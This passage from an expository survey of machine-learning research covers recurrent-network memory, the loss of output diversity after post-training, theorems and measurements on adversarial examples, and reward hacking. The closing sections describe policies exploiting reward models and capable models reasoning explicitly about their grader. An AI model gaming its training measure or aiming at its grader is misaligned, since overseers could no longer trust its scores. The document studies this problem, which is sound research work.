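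He and colleagues measured the gradients in their ordinary deep networks, which already had normalisation layers, and found them healthy. Residual connections therefore do not seem to have helped by curing vanishing gradients, even though the added $x$ contributes a slope of 1. He and colleagues suspected that the ordinary networks learned extremely slowly, but left the reason open. Residual connections removed the condition that every layer had to learn from scratch how to pass information on.

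Recurrent networks had a second problem too. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, call it the curse of memory. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so a small change to a weight affects every update that the memory still reflects. In the simplest case, $h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + x_{t+1}$ with independent random inputs of variance 1, the average squared effect of changing $\lambda$ is

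$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{dh_t}{d\lambda}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, memories fade over about 10 steps and the typical effect (the square root of this) is about 16. With $\lambda = 0.99$, they fade over about 100 steps and the typical effect is about 500. A memory that lasts ten times longer is therefore about 30 times more sensitive, even though nothing in the network explodes. A training step that suits the shorter memory can be far too large for the longer one.

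Zucchet and Orvieto found that it helps if each memory unit feeds back mainly to itself. The sensitivity is then concentrated in a few weights, and a training method that sets a separate step size for each weight can compensate. In their experiments, such networks learned long memories much better than fully connected ones with ten times as many parameters. Their theory covers only linear networks, but LSTMs have similar features, so part of the LSTM's success may have come from an effect its inventors didn't intend.

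The original diagnosis was still correct, and it was far more useful than the record of failure alone. Someone who knew only that training failed at ten steps might have blamed recurrent networks, backpropagation or the task. Hochreiter's product showed that larger weights and faster learning wouldn't help but a factor of exactly 1 might, and the thesis already proposed memory units based on this idea in 1991. If nobody knows why a method fails, its repeated failure is only weak evidence about approaches people haven't tried.

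### How much variety training removes

The current complaint that preference learning reduces variety also rests mainly on repeated observation. After training, language models tend to give similar answers when asked the same question many times. Casper and colleagues classed this problem as tractable, but *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) describes it as "a fundamental shift caused by reinforcement-based alignment".

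In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report the most detailed measurements. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

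| Model line | Fine-tuning on example answers | Direct Preference Optimization | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before preference training, when the models learned to imitate example answers. The Think models learned from 2.3 million examples written by just two other AI models. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a broader mixture, which brought back about 40% of the lost variety on a typical task. In the Instruct line, preference training accounted for about a third of the total loss.

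These results cover one family of fairly small models, and the Think and Instruct lines differ in more than the breadth of their data. They also don't test RLHF with a separate reward model, but *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier study in which that method made summaries less varied, both for the same text and across different texts. However, the 2026 paper also found that some models are more varied than the data they should match, so loss of variety isn't guaranteed.

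Some of the loss of variety is desirable, because a model's answers also become less varied when it stops making mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. The trade-off is clearest in fiction, where an AI judge preferred the stories of the fully trained Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but they were 63% less varied in meaning. The Think model's wording, however, became more varied.

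### Three explanations

One explanation for the loss of variety is that training maximises average reward. If two answers earn the same reward, every mixture of them has the same average, so maximising that average does not favour keeping both. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this is the root cause and that the KL penalty only counteracts it.

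The penalty may not work against it enough. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF and Direct Preference Optimization greatly over-represent the majority's choice when people disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the first of two answers, and the starting model gives both equally often. The Bradley-Terry scores then differ by $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, and the ideal policy's odds are

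$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 60% of labellers prefer the first of two answers and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives that answer 98% of the time, even if the two are synonyms and hardly anyone cares which is used. With $\beta = 1$ the policy would keep the 60–40 split, but it would also give a bad answer 10% of the time if a tenth of labellers chose it by mistake. Developers use a small $\beta$ partly to suppress such answers, but this also suppresses harmless variety.

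According to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Wang and colleagues found that models trained with the usual KL penalty expressed a limited range of political views, and attributed this loss of variety to the penalty itself. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, but only in the weak sense that, as with harmful answers, no probability falls to exactly zero. When two answers have equal rewards, the penalty keeps their original proportions. The loss of variety therefore probably results from a weak penalty combined with small differences in reward, not from the penalty alone.

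The remaining explanation is the labellers' own preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that people tend to favour text that is already likely under the base model, even when choosing between equally correct answers. A reward model that predicts people perfectly will learn this preference too, and more data won't remove it. If the preference adds $\beta$ times the logarithm of an answer's original probability to its reward, training squares the original odds, so a common phrasing that was 9 times as likely as a rare one becomes 81 times as likely.

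None of these explanations accounts for the largest losses of variety in Olmo 3, which came from fine-tuning on example answers, a stage that uses no reward, KL penalty or human comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty either, and it slightly increased variety in one model line and reduced it in the other. The explanations may all be right about preference training and still account for only part of the loss of variety that users notice.

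### Remedies tested so far

Several remedies follow from these explanations. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes scaling rewards by the inverse of each outcome's probability, so that common answers don't reinforce themselves. *Diverse Preference Optimization* changes the training pairs, favouring answers that are rare as well as good. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* splits the KL penalty into its two parts:

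$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards variety, and the other term rewards staying with answers that the starting model finds likely. Giving each term its own weight lets developers encourage more variety without tying the model more closely to its starting point. Models trained this way produced more varied answers than models trained the standard way. But a single weight still controls how strongly the policy reacts to every difference in reward, so preserving synonyms also preserves some bad answers. Nash learning wouldn't preserve the 60–40 split either, since it mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others.

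Changing how people use a finished model has worked less well. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning, to see whether the reasoning was narrowing the answers. Variety didn't recover overall, and accuracy on six tasks fell by 8% to 32%. Broader example answers were more promising, given the 40% recovery in the Instruct line, though some of that recovery may have come simply from retraining the model.

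The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, which is the best evidence against calling the loss a fundamental effect of reinforcement learning. But they don't show that a model can keep its variety while learning to write better stories, because their training didn't reward good fiction and the AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. No model in the Olmo 3 comparison both writes much better stories than the base model and keeps its variety, though nobody has proved that such a model can't exist.

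## Adversarial examples: theorems checked against data

Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to make image classifiers resist adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. Attackers quickly broke most of the early defences. In 2018 several groups offered an explanation by proving that adversarial examples are inevitable if the data are distributed in a certain way. Others then checked whether real images are distributed that way.

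### Small changes to many numbers

The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker may change each number by up to 8, about 3% of the range. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it gets right, and its robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after the attack.

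Such small changes can matter because there are so many. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by +1 or −1, adds up the results and decides by the total. Changing each number by 8 in a random direction typically moves the total by about 440, because the changes mostly cancel out. If every change pushes the total the same way, it moves by 24,576, about 55 times as far. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker can still search for changes whose effects add up.

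The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, which puts the attacker inside the training process:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $y$ is its label, $L$ is the error, and $\delta$ is the change made to the image. For each training image, the computer searches for the change that increases the error most, then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so that the network labels the changed image correctly.

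### Why almost every point is close to an error

The theorems rest on concentration of measure, the fact that in many dimensions almost every point lies close to any region of moderate size. On an ordinary globe with a radius of 1, the northern hemisphere and a strip of width 0.1 beyond the equator cover 55% of the surface. In $n$ dimensions, a hemisphere and a strip of width $\varepsilon$ cover at least

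$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

of the sphere. With 3,072 dimensions and the same strip of 0.1, this is everything except about one point in seven million, even though two random points are typically about 1.57 apart along the surface. The reason is that the squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates have to add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.018. A random point is therefore almost always close to the equator, whichever direction we call north.

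Of all regions that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere has the fewest points within a given distance of it. Among smaller regions of equal area, a round cap has the fewest. A cap that covers 1% of this sphere starts 0.042 from the equator, and about 99% of all points lie within 0.084 of the cap. So if a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere, about 99% of points are within 0.084 of an error, however the errors are arranged and whatever kind of classifier it is.

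Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a theorem of this kind and tested it on an artificial task. They trained a network on 50 million points to distinguish between two spheres in 500 dimensions, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million new points. But a deliberate search found mistakes on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Doubling the distance to the nearest error requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000.

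This theorem doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, and one simple network, given enough data, learned to separate the two spheres perfectly. The theorem therefore links adversarial examples to ordinary mistakes and doesn't show that either is unavoidable.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the result from spheres to any space with the concentration property. They argued that if a classifier is wrong on a noticeable share of the space, then at least half the space is close to an error, and nearly all the rest is close to that half. They left open whether photographs form such a space.

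Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, used a different premise. They assumed nothing about errors, but required that no class of images be packed too densely anywhere. They treated images as points in a cube with sides of length 1, and considered any class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. A random member of that class is either misclassified or within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a different answer, with probability at least

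$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where $U$ is the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the cube. If the class is spread evenly, $U = 1$, and 99.97% of its members are within a distance of 1, in a cube whose diagonal is 55.

Real classes are nothing like this. The CIFAR-10 rules allow a total change of at most 1.74, and at that distance the formula guarantees nothing once $U$ exceeds about two billion. A class spread evenly over only 99% of each number's range would already have a $U$ of about 26 trillion, so the theorem would not show that the class has adversarial examples, though it still might.

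The definition also counts a "different answer" as an adversarial example even if it is correct. If the two classes were the northern and southern hemispheres, nearly every point would lie close to the boundary between them, and a perfect classifier would still count as vulnerable.

Shafahi and colleagues showed that more pixels alone don't make images harder to defend, because enlarging images by repeating each pixel leaves the basic limit unchanged once distances are scaled to match. Enlarged pictures of handwritten digits, with 3,136 pixels, were much easier to defend than CIFAR-10 photographs, with 3,072 values. The researchers attributed the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, and called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, since the limit depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the way distance is measured.

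### Checking the premise on real images

Gilmer and colleagues made the first check themselves, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a region that contained 1% of the images and was an average distance of 6.59 from the others. A real network that misclassified 0.7% of images had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The network's errors were therefore much closer to the other images than the arrangement of the images required.

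Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method. The theory implies that a classifier's error under attack is at least the share of images that lie in or near its region of errors. The smallest possible share, over all regions of a given size, is the limit that concentration imposes. To estimate it for CIFAR-10, they did the following:

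1. Take a classifier's ordinary error rate, such as 12.7%, as the minimum size of the region.
2. Group the most typical images into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the region of errors, and adjust the boxes until the region is just large enough.
4. Expand the region by the change that the attacker is allowed, and count the test images that now fall inside it.

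The method places the errors among unusual images, far from the dense clusters, so an attacker can push few other images into the error regions. The table compares the regions the method found with the best robust classifiers the researchers knew of.

| Images and permitted change | Region found: error before and after attack | Robust classifier: error before and after attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, each pixel by up to 0.3 | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
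| MNIST, total distance up to 1.5 | 1.08% → 2.12% | 1.00% → 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, each number by up to 8/255 | 14.22% → 29.21% | 12.70% → 52.96% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier had an error rate of 53% under attack, but concentration can explain a rate of at most about 29%. On MNIST, the classifier seems to have been close to the limit in the first row but was far from it in the second, which uses the same digits with a different measure of distance.

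This estimate limits how much of the error can be attributed to concentration, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a classifier with an error of 29%. The method only finds a region, and the imagined classifier is defined as correct everywhere outside it. Mahloujifar and colleagues say that learning such a classifier might be much harder, or even infeasible. The true limit could also be lower than 29%, because a better search could find a region that grows less. The method is guaranteed to converge to the true limit only as the numbers of boxes and images increase indefinitely.

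Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier exists if each class lies almost entirely in its own small region and these regions are far enough apart. They call such data "strongly concentrated". Here "concentrated" means that a class is packed into a tiny volume, whereas in the earlier theorems it meant almost the opposite, that the data are spread out so that everything is near everything else.

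In one of their examples, again on the sphere, the first class lies within 0.1 of the north pole and the second is spread evenly over the rest. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the second class is about 1.57 from the pole, so a boundary 0.8 from the pole is about 0.7 away from nearly every point in both classes. This is consistent with the 2018 theorems. The classifier makes almost no errors, so there is no sizeable region of errors for points to lie near, and the first class is far too dense for Shafahi and colleagues' bound to apply.

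Pal and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have most of its members in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. The researchers infer that natural images probably have this structure, since people recognise slightly altered photographs quite reliably. But their general proof doesn't show how to learn the robust classifier from data.

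### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Robust classifiers tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and proved that it is unavoidable in a simple setting with one strong clue and many weak ones.

For example, suppose the strong clue is +1 or −1 and matches the true class 95% of the time. Each of 100 weak clues is a number that averages 0.3 for the first class and −0.3 for the second, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds up the weak clues is right 99.87% of the time. But an attacker who can change every number by 0.6 can make the weak clues of one class look like those of the other, and this classifier is then almost always wrong. A change of 0.6 can't reverse the sign of the strong clue, so a classifier that uses only that clue is right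 95% of the time with or without an attack. No classifier can be right 99.87% of the time without an attack and 95% of the time under one.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered inputs in a simplified version of this example aren't proper adversarial examples, because the attack moves the weak clues all the way to values typical of the other class. In the example above, a typical altered input is more than a million times likelier to have come from the other class, so the classifier's supposed failure is the best answer for the input it receives. Whether that answer counts as a mistake depends on whether the right label is the original input's or the altered input's.

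*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) replies differently, using real data. If every cat photograph is more than twice the permitted change away from every dog photograph, then no altered image can be within the permitted change of both a cat and a dog, and some classifier can label every image correctly, altered or not. The paper found this separation in the image collections it examined, and concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic". It allows that cats and dogs might come closer in an unlimited supply of photographs, but such cases were too rare to appear in the test sets.

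This reply answers the claim that no accurate and robust classifier can exist for these images. It doesn't explain how to train one, and in practice robust models are considerably less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The 98 robust models in the standard CIFAR-10 test averaged 12 points lower in clean accuracy than the best ordinary model, and about 7.6 points lower than ordinary models of the same or similar design.

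The loss of accuracy that comes with robustness seems to be shrinking, though. The robust CIFAR-10 classifier from 2018 in the table above had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 47.0%. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% and 75.3%. If models could become robust only by losing accuracy, the two wouldn't have risen together, so much of the early loss probably came from the training methods. But the newer model still misclassifies 6.4% of ordinary images, about 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary model.

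### What more computation can buy

Another possibility is that robust models are simply too small and have seen too few images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this by training networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial images, for a total of 233 combinations of network and dataset. They then fitted a curve to the results. For artificial images of perfect quality, it has the form

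$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is the error measure used in training, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. $E$ is what would remain with unlimited resources.

The curve showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. With a better balance, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record from about 71% to 73.71%. The curve also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that even reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is more than a hundred million times the computation behind their record model. At any scale, each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training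 step, because it includes a search for harmful changes.

They then asked why the curve levels off below 100%. Three people classified the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the record model, and got about 64% right on average. Assuming these people would have classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

In many cases, people mislabeled an image because the alteration had changed what it showed. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because they no longer matched their original labels. Some no longer showed any clear object, and in 39% of the invalid images most people saw the same wrong object as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

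So part of the apparent limit came from the test, which marked some reasonable answers as errors. An attack changes each pixel value only slightly, but to fool a robust network it has to alter features that people also use. In a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, that can be enough to make one animal look like another. This is consistent with the finding that image classes are well separated, because an altered cat can look like a dog without being close to any actual photograph of a dog.

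The human figure is rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and they also got more than a tenth of the same images wrong before any alteration. The attack was aimed at the network, so the figure doesn't show how people would do against an attack designed for them. The plateau is extrapolated far beyond any actual training run, for one family of networks and one training method, so its agreement with the human figure could be partly a coincidence. The figure of $10^{30}$ operations applies to the methods of 2024, and a more efficient method could lower it, as Bartoldson and colleagues point out.

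### Robust models still don't see as people do

A network could score high on this test and still divide the world into categories differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) examined four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures to which two of the classifiers confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements per picture.

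Each classifier agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted the same judgements 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four classifiers had to average 50%, because whenever two of them disagree, a person's choice matches exactly one. But a classifier that shared people's categories would have matched their choices in most of its disagreements and scored well above the others, and none did.

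The result for 17 other robust models is easier to interpret, since the researchers hadn't used them to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 agreed with people no more often than the rest did.

Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only in a small neighbourhood around each natural image. It doesn't directly determine where the boundary between two categories lies in the large space between those neighbourhoods. They chose their pictures from that space to be difficult for robust models, so the percentages don't describe performance on ordinary photographs.

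### The record in 2026

When Bunzel analysed RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for such tests, in July 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry had 75.28% robust accuracy. That entry came from *MeanSparse* (2024), which filtered out small variations in the internal signals of Bartoldson and colleagues' already trained network. This raised robust accuracy by about 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.05 points. None of the models in Bunzel's comparison is newer than 2024, so the record had stood for about two years, although fewer people may have been trying to beat it.

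In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported 76.63% without any adversarial training. Its model behaves partly at random, so it has to be tested with a different version of the attack, and the two figures aren't comparable. The best earlier result the paper gives for a random model under the same kind of attack is 71.29%. Attackers broke several random defences in 2018.

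Progress since 2018 has also narrowed the gap that Mahloujifar and colleagues measured. The MeanSparse model misclassifies 6.4% of ordinary images and 24.7% of attacked ones. In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues' method found a region that grew from 5.9% to 18.1% of images under the same attack, so 18.1% is the most error under attack that concentration could force at that ordinary error rate. The MeanSparse model's error under attack is less than 7 points above that limit, compared with 24 points for the 2018 classifier. Concentration could therefore account for most of the remaining error, though it may account for less.

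Nobody has proved that adversarial examples are inevitable for natural photographs, and the theorems of 2018 do not rule out much better classifiers than anyone has trained. The stronger evidence for a limit is that the known methods improve slowly and would need an unrealistic amount of computation to match people. Language models are also vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead them. Casper and colleagues class exploitable policies as a tractable problem, but Bartoldson and colleagues cite research that considers whether making such large models robust might be impractical or even futile.

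## Controlled experiments: reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training while doing badly at what it was meant to measure. RLHF can lead to it because training pushes the policy towards whatever answers the reward model scores highly, including bad ones that it overrates. This is similar to an attacker's search for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Casper and colleagues call reward hacking fundamental because it remains possible as long as the reward model is imperfect.

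That reason supports only the weak claim that optimising an imperfect measure can make results worse. People often mean something stronger, that it does so by default in ordinary training runs. Some go further and say that the damage grows without limit as training continues or as models become more capable. Proofs can establish what is possible, but to find out how often and how badly things go wrong, researchers need experiments in which they change one thing, such as the length of training, and hold the rest fixed.

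### When a measure can't be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the true reward that a policy earns on average, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average score on the measure. The measure is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

$$J_1(\pi) > J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) < J_2(\pi')$$

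Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the score and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the measure counts only the attic, it's hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much. A measure that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. To raise its score, the robot has to clean more of the counted rooms, and the most it can lose in exchange is the kitchen.

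This changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 and scores 0. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise is worth 0.5 and scores 0.5, so the same measure is now hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Suppose the possible policies include every small adjustment to some policy's probabilities, and neither the measure nor the true reward is the same for all policies. Then the measure is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does. This still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

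The range of policies is therefore the crucial premise. Skalse and colleagues proved that a safe imperfect measure always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem lacked, which rules out lists of two policies. A measure can only rank two policies correctly, in reverse or as equal.

Comparing only two policies can still be the right approach. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward isn't hackable between the starting policy and the policy that is best according to that reward. This guarantee is far weaker than Skalse and colleagues' standard, but it addresses whether full optimisation would leave the model worse than it started, which developers care about.

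The definition also applies however small the loss is. If a reward model is never wrong by more than 0.01 on any answer, the policy that maximises its score is at most 0.02 worse than the best policy. But the reward model almost certainly still counts as hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive for this kind of reason. Skalse and colleagues agree that it is arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, a measure of dishwashing is hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, but a robot is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes.

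### Measures that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimising a measure must eventually do harm. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, the measure covers only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they measure only the first two. The resource limit is that the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

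| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Measured total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Measure fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimisation helps, because revenue and engagement start low and improving them does little harm. Beyond 5, each further gain does more harm than good, but the measured total keeps rising.

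The loss is limited here because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the omitted attributes can fall far enough, the true total eventually drops below any level, whatever the optimisation algorithm. The proof requires that the measure stays fixed, that optimisation continues indefinitely, and that every large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. The last condition typically holds when each attribute has diminishing returns.

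The result no longer holds if a premise is dropped. If the system can keep the omitted attributes constant, every gain on a suitably chosen measure is a real gain, although in practice it is hard to keep attributes constant when nobody has listed them. The true total also improves steadily if people keep switching the measure to what currently matters most to them and the system doesn't waste resources. A wasteful system could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacts, so updating the measure doesn't help in the worst case.

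RLHF does not require a fixed measure or endless optimisation, because developers can stop training and collect new judgements. The theorem is a strong argument against optimising a fixed, incomplete measure indefinitely, but only a weak one against a training run that ends.

### How far a reward model can be trusted

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes during optimisation. Human evaluation would have taken an enormous number of judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and could check the gold score at every point.

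They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. In both cases the gold score typically rose and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

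Here $\alpha$ describes how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit fades.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero, which is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The gold score there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$. For best-of-$n$ the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so $d = 2$ corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. Choosing from 60,000 gives a score of 0.66, and choosing from about 24 million is no better than taking the first answer.

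Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions then fit new results for up to 60,000. The pattern holds only on average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers was a sponge, the best of 100 was a confused description of a tornado, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, which got a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

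Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about the same and $\beta$ shrank as the reward model grew. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a score of $\beta d$, so small changes in $\beta$ shift the peak considerably. With $\alpha = 1$, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and raises its score from 1.36 to 1.79. More labels also helped, once there were more than about 2,000.

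### Why the true score falls

Random errors alone wouldn't explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean then has, on average, a true reward 1 point above the mean. Optimising the score would therefore raise the true reward by half as much on average, not lower it.

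Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. This is a failure of generalisation, so training the reward model on more unusual answers should delay it.

The experiment gives less support to the claim that the damage grows with capability. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both policies. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and warn that these models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

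The fitted curves also don't show that the damage is unlimited, even though both formulas fall without limit. When answers have limited length, choosing the highest-scoring one from larger and larger samples eventually yields the answer with the highest possible score, and that answer's true value is finite. The formulas must therefore break down somewhere beyond the range Gao and colleagues tested.

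The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved along the curve but didn't raise the curve, although this may depend on the training settings. Stopping early works only if developers know roughly where the peak is. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a gold model, but developers need new human judgements to find it.

Gao and colleagues also calculated, but did not test, what would happen if developers collected fresh labels and trained a new reward model several times during a run. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in each round and the distances add up, then with $k$ rounds the peak is $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high. The peak can't keep rising indefinitely, because the formula breaks down when each round is very short. Still, the calculation suggests that much of the damage comes from relying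 on one reward model for too long.

Over-optimisation still occurs when the reward model is removed, so it isn't specific to RLHF in the strict sense. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied Direct Preference Optimization and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model, and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods as well. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

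The gold model substitutes for people, but it is itself a reward model, so it may share some of the small models' mistakes. The experiment also treats the gold model's labels as the truth, so it leaves out cases where the evaluators themselves are misled.

### Models that aim at the grader

A policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes without knowing that a reward model exists, but more capable models sometimes reason explicitly about the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards proper work, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that wants to do the task properly.

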